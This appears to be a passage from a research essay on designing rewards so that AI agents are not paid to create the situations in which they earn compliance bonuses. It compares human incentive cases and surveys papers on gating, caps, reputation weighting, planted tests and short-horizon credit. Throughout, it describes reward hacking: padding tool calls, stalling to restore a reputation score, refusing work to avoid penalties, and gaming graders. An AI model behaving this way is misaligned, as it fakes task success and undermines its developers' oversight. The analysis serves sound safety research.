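An experiment can separate the effect of a payment from everything else happening in a city or an industry. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence level. They could accept the answer or classify the image themselves from a list of 16 categories.

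The researchers divided participants at random into three groups of 60. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, with a 6-pence bonus for their own right answers on images where the AI had low confidence. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group.

The bonus was meant to make up for the effort of thinking. If the effort is worth λ to someone who gets the answer right with probability P, the bonus that exactly makes up for it is

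bonus = λ / P.

Someone who is right half the time and values the effort at 1 penny breaks even with a bonus of 2 pence per correct answer. A bonus of 3 pence overpays them by half a penny per attempt on average, so they gain by choosing to "think" even when the AI's answer is just as good.

Participants who could earn a bonus on any image accepted the AI's answer 13% of the time, compared with 50.5% in the group without bonuses. In the third group, the share was 10.1% on images with a bonus and 45.2% on images without one. The comparison within the third group overstates the bonus's effect, because the bonus applied only where the AI's confidence was low, and people have good reason to trust it less there. The averages also give more weight to participants whose choices varied least, so people who almost never accepted the AI's answer count for more. The difference between the randomly assigned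 groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

Many people took the bonus without working out the answer themselves. When every image carried a bonus, participants chose to classify an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without bonuses. Some of these matches must be honest agreement. But one participant wrote that they chose to "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was right, and another wrote that they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment" when the AI confirmed an answer.

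Holstein and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2% with a bonus on every image and rose to 65.3% with the targeted bonus. These differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to establish with 60 people per group, although the paper reports them as highly significant. The experiment is better evidence about what people choose to do than about how well they do it. It is also closer to a model choosing to ask a question than to rat farming, because participants could enter the rewarded situation at will but couldn't create more images.

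### Why rewards attract and penalties don't

Suppose a town wants workshops to stop tipping barrels of solvent into the river. It can pay them $50 for every barrel they hand in, or fine them $50 for every barrel they tip out. Under either policy, a workshop that has a barrel is $50 better off handing it in than tipping it out. But the payment, unlike the fine, also makes it profitable to fill barrels, so a workshop that can fill one for $20 will fill as many as it can.

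Legal scholars and economists have debated for decades whether the law should charge people for harm or pay them for doing good. Donald Wittman's *Liability for Harm or Restitution for Benefit?* (1984) examines when each is appropriate. Brian Galle, in *The Tragedy of the Carrots* (2012), argues that penalties are usually better, partly because the prospect of payment can encourage the harm the government wants to reduce. Penalties are also cheap when they work, since the government pays nothing if everyone obeys.

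Penalties have the opposite effect, giving people a reason to stay away. In *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), William Landes and Richard Posner considered a law that punished strong swimmers for failing to save someone. Some of those swimmers would avoid the beach, leaving drowning people with fewer rescuers. Similarly, the penalty-only design in the ten-step model gave even a compliant agent a reason to avoid triggers.

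Gerrit De Geest and Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci defend rewards on different grounds in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013). To set a fair penalty, a lawmaker must know what to expect of each person. If the lawmaker gets this wrong, the penalty falls on people who could never have complied, whereas a reward leaves them no worse off. It is reasonable to reward a discovery with a research grant, but it would be absurd to fine every scientist who failed to make one.

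In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) use a mathematical model of teams racing to develop a technology. Teams that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything. If skipping it makes a team 1.5 times as fast, society is better off with every team being careful when the risk is above 33%, but teams that copy their most successful rivals mostly skip it until the risk reaches 78%. Punishing careless teams can help between those two figures, but below 33% it holds back work that would benefit society. Rewarding careful teams with faster progress avoids that drawback and still keeps development safe in several scenarios.

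But the teams in this model can't create extra occasions to be careful, so the model leaves out the main objection to rewards. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's case for the research grant leaves it out too, because a scientist can't easily manufacture undiscovered facts the way a factory can manufacture waste.

### Rescuers who caused the danger

For centuries, the law of the sea has let people who voluntarily save a ship or its cargo claim a share of the value saved, which is called salvage. A captain could in theory profit by endangering another ship and then saving it. Under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, rescuers can lose all or part of their payment to the extent that their own fault made the rescue necessary or more difficult. They can also lose it for fraud or other dishonest conduct.

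The rule applies even when nobody created the danger on purpose. In *The Clarita and The Clara*, an 1874 US Supreme Court case, a tug was towing a burning ferry when the rope burned through. The ferry drifted into a schooner and set it on fire. The tug's crew put out the fire on the schooner and claimed salvage. The court rejected the claim because the crew should have towed the ferry with a chain.

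Salvage law rewards people who respond to a danger, but not if they caused it. Courts can therefore award generous payments without making it profitable to cause shipwrecks, but only if they can establish who was at fault. This is fairly easy with one tug and one schooner, but harder with a chemical plant, where some waste is unavoidable and nobody outside can say exactly how much. The CDM's regulators instead set a limit based on past waste ratios, and factories had enough control over their waste to stay at that limit. The next section discusses whether developers can apply the salvage rule in training AI systems.

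### Regulators who need violations

Paying inspectors a bounty for each violation raises the same problem, because they lose income when people start obeying the law. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government licenses to check AI companies. A regulator can be vigilant, which lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or lax, which avoids that loss but catches nobody.

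The government can pay the regulator in two ways. Under a bounty, the regulator receives 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Under vigilance pay, it receives 1.2 for each company it oversees, but loses the money if the government finds a violation it missed. Companies compete in pairs, and if both are unsafe, the regulator has to catch both to keep its pay.

| How companies behave | Bounty, vigilant | Bounty, lax | Vigilance pay, vigilant | Vigilance pay, lax |
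|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is vigilant | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies can often see how carefully their regulator works. Under a bounty, a vigilant regulator then deters companies from being unsafe, so it has nobody to catch. It earns −1 and stops being vigilant, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Under vigilance pay, a vigilant regulator earns 0.2, while a lax one loses its payment.

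A bounty of 1.2 is too small to make vigilance worthwhile even when every company is unsafe, so these particular figures favour vigilance pay. A bounty of 2 would earn a vigilant regulator 0.2 as long as companies stayed unsafe, but once they responded by becoming safe, the regulator would again earn −1. No bounty is large enough to solve this, because the regulator collects it only while companies are unsafe.

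Worse, the bounty rewards a lax regulator if it catches even a few of the violations that companies commit only because it is lax. If it catches 10% of unsafe companies and the bounty is 2, for example, it earns 0.2 per company. The model doesn't include regulators that actively encourage violations, but a bounty would reward that as well.

Vigilance pay can make regulators complacent, because a lax regulator earns more than a vigilant one if companies are always safe. It also requires the government to find the violations that regulators missed. If the government found only half of them, a lax regulator in the last row would keep an average of 0.6, while a vigilant one would earn 0.2. The government would then have to pay more than 2 per company to make vigilance the better choice. Bova and colleagues therefore say that governments would still need strong monitoring of their own.

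### People foresee the payment

A factory and a trained agent face the same incentive. The human cases show that people act on it on a large scale, with real money at stake and despite rules designed to prevent it.

People can anticipate such a gain before they receive any of it. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that factories increased their waste in the years that the CDM used to set their limits, before they had earned any credits. Outsiders could anticipate the gain too. In an early comment on the rules, Schneider and colleagues warned that credits would greatly affect the cost of making the refrigerant. Reinforcement learning doesn't give a model this foresight, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model has already tried. A model that has learned what its graders favour, as Højmark and colleagues' models did from invented documents, comes closer to having the foresight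 of a factory manager.

A model may be more thorough than people once it has found the exploit. Some factory managers passed up credits they could easily have earned, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the opportunity or didn't want to pollute. A model has no comparable reason to hold back unless the reward or its earlier training supplies one, and over thousands of attempts, training can reinforce behavior whose gains are too small for a person to bother with.

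The difference between factories and models matters most when the payment stops. Factories cut their waste as soon as they could no longer earn credits for it, and one shut down until the next crediting year began. A model usually stops receiving rewards when its developer releases it, but it keeps the habits that the rewards produced. If a bonus has taught a model to cause the situations it is rewarded for handling, the developer has to train that habit out, because removing the bonus won't stop it.

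## How can compliance be rewarded without making its occasions attractive?

A developer can avoid teaching an agent to seek out chances to comply by penalising violations and giving no bonus for compliance. This removes the agent's reason to cause triggers but gives it a reason to avoid them, and the safest way to do that may be to stop working.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work can be lost this way. The agent is a newcomer to a small simulated community, such as a café, and has two errands, for example ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary rules about things like which door to use or how to queue. Nobody tells the newcomer the rule, but a red cross marks anyone who breaks it.

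The researchers trained agents with DQN for a million steps on each rule, using two kinds of neural network. Agents gained 10 points for each errand and lost 0.1 for each step, 20 for breaking the rule and 5 for a collision. The researchers then trained the same networks without the penalties for rule-breaking and collisions, and tested all of them in the familiar café.

| | Simple network, no penalties | Simple network, penalties | Image-style network, no penalties | Image-style network, penalties |
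|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errands completed | 100.0% | 10.7% | 98.3% | 16.0% |
| Both errands completed with no violation | 6.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

With penalties, the agents completed far fewer errands and gained only two and six successful episodes out of 150. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of episodes they did nothing else, because waiting could earn more than completing the errands while breaking the rule. Without discounting or collisions, an agent that completes both errands in 30 steps and breaks the rule twice earns 20 − 3 − 40 = −23, while one that waits through all 200 steps of a training episode earns −20.

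Li and colleagues removed the two penalties together, so the comparison can't show how much of the waiting was to avoid collisions. The penalties may also have prevented many violations that the table leaves out, because an agent that stands still usually breaks no rule but doesn't count as successful.

The Pac-Man agent under the vegan rule lost little by comparison and won more games than before. It could see which action would bring the penalty, whereas the newcomer had to work that out. The errands could be done without breaking the rules, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, completed both without a violation in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers told it the rule. Penalties therefore seem to reduce performance only a little when an agent can easily recognise a violation, but a lot when it can't.

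Rewarding the newcomer for progress didn't solve the problem. With 6 added to the reward for each step towards the goal and 6 subtracted for each step away, the two networks completed 39.0% and 54.7% of errands, but only 8.7% and 7.3% without violations. The change led them to complete more errands but not to obey the rule more reliably.

### Rewarding good conduct only when the work is right

Developers who want to keep a bonus often use outcome gating, which means giving the bonus only when the task was done correctly. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the web and answer medical questions in a set format. They first added a format score to the reward whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score went up and down without improving. The model had learned to force out an answer before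 it ran out of space, even a wrong one, because it was rewarded for the format alone.

They then used this reward instead:

| Answer | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With gating, correctness and format improved together. The evidence is a pair of training curves, but the contrast between them is clear enough to show that gating can stop a model from neglecting its task to collect a bonus. The experiment didn't test whether gating stops a model from creating triggers, because each question needs only one formatted answer.

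*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives figures for the model mentioned earlier that earned separate points for good conduct. The model was a search agent that earned these points for things like basing answers on retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its training reward rose to about 0.50 while its share of exactly right answers fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma suspected that long responses were being cut off, but doubling the length limit didn't prevent the collapse.

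The repair was to multiply the conduct points by a gate:

reward = F + [F / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)] × conduct points,

where F, also written as the small f in the exponent, measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer matches the correct one. The gate is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Because it opens gradually, a nearly right answer still earns something for good conduct. In a comparison run without the gate, the agent did worse.

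Verma also warns that gating fails on very hard tasks. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gated reward is almost never given and the model learns nothing about conduct. This matters more for a safety rule than for formatting, since an agent should ask before deleting a file even in a task it is going to fail. Suppose that breaking the rule brings an immediate gain of 3, as in the ten-step model, and that the task succeeds half the time. A gated bonus must then be larger than 6 to outweigh that gain. In a task that always succeeds, a bonus of 6 would make causing a trigger worth 4. The designer must therefore choose between a bonus that is too small for hard tasks and one that is too attractive in easy ones, unless a penalty also discourages breaking the rule.

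Making the bonus small is another way to protect correctness. *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and smaller amounts for correct formatting and for finishing properly. Liu, Li and colleagues chose the smaller amounts so that no combination could lift a wrong answer above a right one, and confirmed the ranking on 1,000 tasks. The same test showed that a model can still raise its reward by formatting a wrong answer better. On a problem the model can't solve, better formatting is the only improvement training can reinforce. Lin and colleagues found that their ungated format score interfered with learning even though it was a small part of the total reward.

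### Padding a right answer up to the limit

Gating leaves a model free to earn extra bonuses on tasks it gets right, so some designers also cap the total. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted a search agent to keep trying when its first queries failed. They gave it a bonus for using tools such as web search:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward.

The bonus is proportional to the answer reward, which is 0.9 for a fully right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns no bonus however long the agent searches. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls. Before other deductions and an overall limit on the reward, a fully right answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 1.035 after 30.

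Twenty needless searches thus add only 0.09, but that can still have a large effect on training. Nong and colleagues use a relative of GRPO that also divides by the spread of rewards, so if three right answers used 10 calls each and a fourth used 30, training would reinforce the fourth as strongly as if its reward were much higher than the others. When a model gets every attempt right, the number of searches is the main difference left to reinforce, and this happens more often as the model's accuracy improves. A separate penalty of 0.05 for each repeated passage discourages searches that retrieve the same text again, since one repeat loses more than the 0.045 that ten more searches can add.

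The trained agent averaged 54.9 calls in tests, well above the cap of 30. Another version had the same bonus but kept every old search result in view, and it averaged 29.5. The bonus can't directly explain calls beyond the thirtieth, and Nong and colleagues think that removing old results helped the agent continue searching. But they trained no version without the bonus, so we can't tell from their results how many of the first 30 calls were padding.

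A cap on a compliance bonus also removes the reward for complying once the agent reaches the cap. Suppose an agent in the ten-step model can earn the bonus of 4 only once per task. It still gains by causing one trigger in a task that would have had none, much as the factories produced waste up to their limit. Once it has earned the bonus, complying with a second trigger earns 0, while violating earns 3. The cap limits how many triggers are worth causing, but the designer still needs a penalty for violations so that the agent does better by complying with later triggers.

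### Using the agent's record instead of a bonus

A designer can also reduce an agent's task rewards when it breaks rules. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a reputation between 0 and 1 and multiplies its positive task rewards by that number. It also enlarges negative rewards as the reputation falls, up to double. A violation lowers the reputation at once, and steps without a violation slowly restore it. At a reputation of 1, the agent earns its normal task reward and can't earn more by complying again, so a car gains nothing by finding pedestrians to stop for.

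They illustrate this with a walk to a goal worth 100, in which each step subtracts 1 and a social rule forbids crossing the lawn. The table shows how the return from each of three routes varies with the number of rule-following steps needed to restore a reputation from 0 to 1.

| Steps to recover | Most serious trespass | Less serious trespass | Goes round the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
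| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

Slowing recovery lowers the return from trespassing without affecting agents that take the lawful route, so a designer can slow it until the lawful route has the higher return.

But the table compares only three fixed routes, and an agent can also stall. When recovery takes five steps, the worst trespasser earns little because it reaches the goal with a reputation of only 0.26. If it takes one step back and one step forward before reaching the goal, its reputation returns to 1 and its return rises from 15 to about 81. Even when recovery takes nine steps, six extra moves would give it a return of about 70, slightly more than the lawful route earns. By the same calculation, stalling stops being worthwhile if recovery takes 15 steps. Varys and colleagues didn't test such detours, but their formula rewards them, so a designer has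 to account for an agent that breaks a rule and then waits for its reputation to recover.

The way compliance is recorded also affects whether an agent gains by causing triggers. If the weight were the share of triggers in which the agent complied, an agent with one violation in two triggers could raise its record from 50% to 90% by causing eight more easy triggers and complying in each. In HAVA, any step without a violation improves the record, so causing triggers has no advantage over waiting.

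HAVA enforces its strictest rules without reward, using a program that replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. This removes the need for a bonus wherever software can recognise the forbidden action, as when an operating system blocks file deletions that haven't been approved. It doesn't work for rules such as "don't pressure the user", which no program can check reliably.

In a simulated road junction, Varys and colleagues combined strict traffic rules with habits learned from simulated human drivers. The agent took about 225 time steps to cross, close to the human range of 217 to 225. An agent with only the traffic rules took 150, because it accelerated abruptly to avoid stopping. The slower driving was intended, but the comparison shows how much a rule can slow an agent down. No version had a compliance bonus, so the experiment doesn't test for trigger-seeking.

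Constrained reinforcement learning takes a related approach. The designer sets a limit, such as an average of one violation per 100 tasks, and the agent maximises its task reward within that limit. A common algorithm raises the penalty for violations when the agent is over the limit and lowers it when the agent is below it. The designer chooses how much harm to tolerate instead of guessing the penalty, and the penalty needn't grow so large that the agent stops working. But if the limit is very strict and the rule is hard to learn, the agent may still do best by waiting.

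The limit should apply to violations per task, not to the share of triggers that end in a violation. An agent that breaks the rule in one of ten triggers exceeds a 5% limit. It could then meet the limit by causing ten more triggers and complying in all of them, without preventing any violations.

### Deciding which occasions count

An agent can't gain by causing triggers if its payment depends only on triggers it can't influence. Whether random audits meet this condition depends on what the auditor selects. Suppose the auditor checks a random tenth of all triggers and pays 40 for each one handled properly, instead of paying 4 for every trigger. The agent still earns an average of 4 for each extra trigger, so its incentive to cause triggers hasn't changed.

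The designer can instead plant a fixed number of test triggers in each task, at random times, and reward compliance only on those. With two test triggers and a bonus of 4 for each, a compliant agent earns 8 in bonuses whether it causes ten other triggers or none. The tests should include harmless situations that resemble dangerous ones, since Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to raise false alarms when too little in their training discouraged it.

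Rewarding compliance only in planted tests removes the incentive to cause, prolong or split triggers, as long as the agent can't alter the tests. But an agent that can tell the tests from real situations could choose to comply only in the tests, so they have to be realistic, which takes work. The designer also has to hope that good conduct in the tests carries over to real situations.

Another option is to keep real triggers but withhold the reward for any that the agent caused, as salvage law does for rescuers at fault. Unlike a salvage court, a software developer can often test what the agent caused by restoring an earlier state and trying again. Suppose 90% of replays reach a trigger after the agent's command, compared with 20% after an ordinary command. Multiplying the bonus by 20/90 reduces it from 4 to 0.89. The agent then expects 0.8 from either command (90% of 0.89 or 20% of 4), so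 it gains nothing by making the trigger more likely.

The calculation depends on what someone chooses as the "ordinary command". If the agent moves a sofa to clean behind it, the fair comparison could be a robot that leaves the sofa alone or one that moves it more gently. In a long task, dozens of earlier actions may have contributed to a trigger. Replays take a lot of resources, and they aren't possible after an action that affects real people.

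Withholding the bonus when the agent caused the trigger can also make things worse if nothing else changes. In the bonus-only design, an agent that causes a trigger earns 8 if it complies without a bonus and 11 if it violates the rule. Honest work earns 10, so the agent would have a reason to cause triggers in order to break the rule. A designer who withholds the bonus therefore also has to penalise violations that follow triggers the agent caused.

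### Crediting each step separately

With short-horizon credit, the designer can keep the bonus without letting it reinforce the earlier action that caused the trigger. MONA, the method that kept Farquhar and colleagues' agent from blocking the camera, trains each step on its own reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The agent still learns to plan, but only to the extent that the overseer can see why a step is useful.

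In the ten-step model, causing a trigger loses 1, so under MONA the action would have to earn more than 1 in approval to be worthwhile. An overseer who sees the robot emptying its dustbag on the floor has no reason to approve.

An overseer can still misjudge a single step. Asking permission looks prudent, so an overseer may approve a needless request, and if the agent also receives the bonus immediately, shortening its horizon doesn't remove the incentive to ask. An agent can split one purchase into ten forms and earn credit for each. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to replace multi-step hacking with single-step hacking, which is easier to deal with.

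MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Suppose a programming agent spends 20 minutes building a tool that would later save it two hours. Ordinary training can reinforce this because the whole task goes better. Under MONA, the overseer has to approve the tool when the agent starts building it, before anyone has seen the benefit. Estimating the approval from the final result would solve that problem, but in the loan review experiment it also brought back the manipulation. A developer also needs a judgement for every step, which takes a lot of work in tasks with hundreds of steps.

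### Giving the model its reward anyway

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers a model that already wants reward. Assigning a high score takes almost no resources, so the essay proposes giving the model nearly all the reward it wants on every task, unless the developer catches it undermining human control. A small extra bonus for good work would keep the model trying to do well.

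In the essay's example, developers find that a model wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of getting 0, so they give it 1 after every task. They can calculate the training update this reward would produce without applying the update to the model in use. A model with this preference has little to gain from ten needless confirmations, since it already gets the guaranteed 1. But if a small bonus still depends on the number of confirmations, a weaker version of the original incentive remains.

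The reward still has a condition, which works only if the developer can detect serious misconduct. The essay also warns that a satisfied model may put in less effort, or that more ambitious goals may have more influence once the desire for reward is satisfied. A model's preferences are also difficult to find out. When the author tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose between charitable donations, and in the other it refused to choose.

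This is a proposal for using a trained model, and no training results support it. It couldn't teach a rule, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt gets the same reward. It also wouldn't help with a model that causes triggers out of habit rather than to get reward.

### Comparing the remedies

None of these designs removes all four ways of collecting more bonuses without some drawback or condition. In the table, "yes" means that the design, if implemented as intended, removes the gain from the behaviour.

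| Design | Causing | Prolonging | Splitting | Relabelling | Main cost | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a penalty for bad answers can also cause needless refusals | The agent may avoid work | Merchant, Pac-Man and *NormGym*, with no matching bonus in the last two |
| Bonus equal to ordinary work, plus a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each trigger replaces ordinary work | Only while ordinary work earns enough | The designer has to know what ordinary work is worth | Arithmetic only |
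| Outcome gating | Only in failed tasks | Only in failed tasks | Only in failed tasks | Only if it makes the task fail | Weak bonus in hard tasks | Direct comparisons for format and search conduct, not for trigger-seeking |
| Cap on the bonus | Above the cap | Above the cap | Above the cap | Above the cap | No bonus for later triggers | One search agent, with no version without the bonus |
| Task reward weighted by reputation | Yes | Mostly, but stalling can restore a bad record | Yes | Yes, if the refused task earns nothing | Needs reliable detection of violations | A grid and a simulated junction |
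| Limit on violations per task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if over-caution avoids violations | Waiting may be the easiest way to meet a strict limit | No test here for trigger-seeking |
| Payment only for planted tests | Yes | Yes, if the tests have a fixed length | Yes | Only if tests include harmless lookalikes | Realistic tests are hard to build | Arithmetic only |
| No bonus for agent-caused triggers | If the designer can establish cause | If the designer can establish cause | If the designer can establish cause | No | Replays, and a penalty to keep the rule in force | Arithmetic only |
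| Short-horizon credit | Yes, unless the overseer approves | Partly | No | No | Loses strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise | Related tasks, without a compliance bonus |
| Nearly guaranteed reward | If the model wants reward | If the model wants reward | If the model wants reward | If the model wants reward | Less effort, and other goals may take over | Proposal only |

For long agent tasks, a reasonable first choice is a small bonus and a penalty, plus hard technical limits on any action that software can block. Rewards for planted tests would be worth adding when the agent can strongly influence real triggers. Outcome gating suits minor rules, such as those on formatting, better than safety rules, which should apply even when the task fails.

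Some tasks allow a more specific remedy from earlier sections, such as scoring a solution by its worst step, crediting each answer separately (as SCoRe does), rewarding a question for the information it brings, or making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown.

### Counting triggers as well as compliance

A developer can test any of these designs by training several copies of a model on the same tasks and varying only the reward. The usual measure is how often the model complies when a rule applies, but this rate can rise while the model's overall conduct gets worse. The following invented figures show how.

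| In 100 tasks | Trained without a bonus | Trained with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 20 | 100 |
| Compliance within triggers | 80% | 95% |
| Violations | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks completed | 80 | 70 |

With the bonus, the model meets five times as many triggers, breaks the rule slightly more often in total and finishes less work. A reader who saw only the compliance rate would conclude that the bonus had worked.

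A developer can isolate the effect of the bonus by keeping the difference in reward between complying and violating constant. In the ten-step model, the developer would train copies with a bonus and penalty of 0 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 4 and 0. Complying is better by 1 in every case, so all the copies have the same reason to obey once a trigger occurs. If the copy with a bonus of 4 meets more triggers than the others, the higher reward during triggers is the likely cause. Another copy, trained with neither bonus nor penalty, shows how often triggers occur when the rule has no effect on reward.

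That comparison is needed because counts can rise for other reasons. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent made excessive tool calls after every reward and penalty was removed except the one for its answers. A more capable model may also get further in each task and meet more actions that need permission. The developer should therefore record how much work each copy completes and, where possible, use replays to check which triggers the copy's own actions caused. Some tasks should contain no natural trigger, so that needless ones are easy to spot. Others should contain harmless lookalikes, to show whether the model relabels them as triggers.

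Detecting small differences requires many tasks. If triggers occur in 20% of tasks without a bonus, the developer needs roughly 1,100 independent tasks per copy of the model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Training results also vary by chance, so each reward setting needs several separate training runs. The developer should run all the tests with the reward switched off, to measure which habits the model has kept.

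Finding no extra triggers wouldn't prove a bonus is safe, since the model may never have tried causing one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned.

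The developer can address this by repeating the test with copies that have first seen a few examples of causing a trigger and then complying, much as Khalifa and colleagues did with cheating. If those copies keep causing triggers under a bonus of 4 but stop under a bonus of 1, the larger bonus is sustaining the behaviour. If they stop under both, the behaviour probably loses them more reward in these tasks than in the ten-step model.
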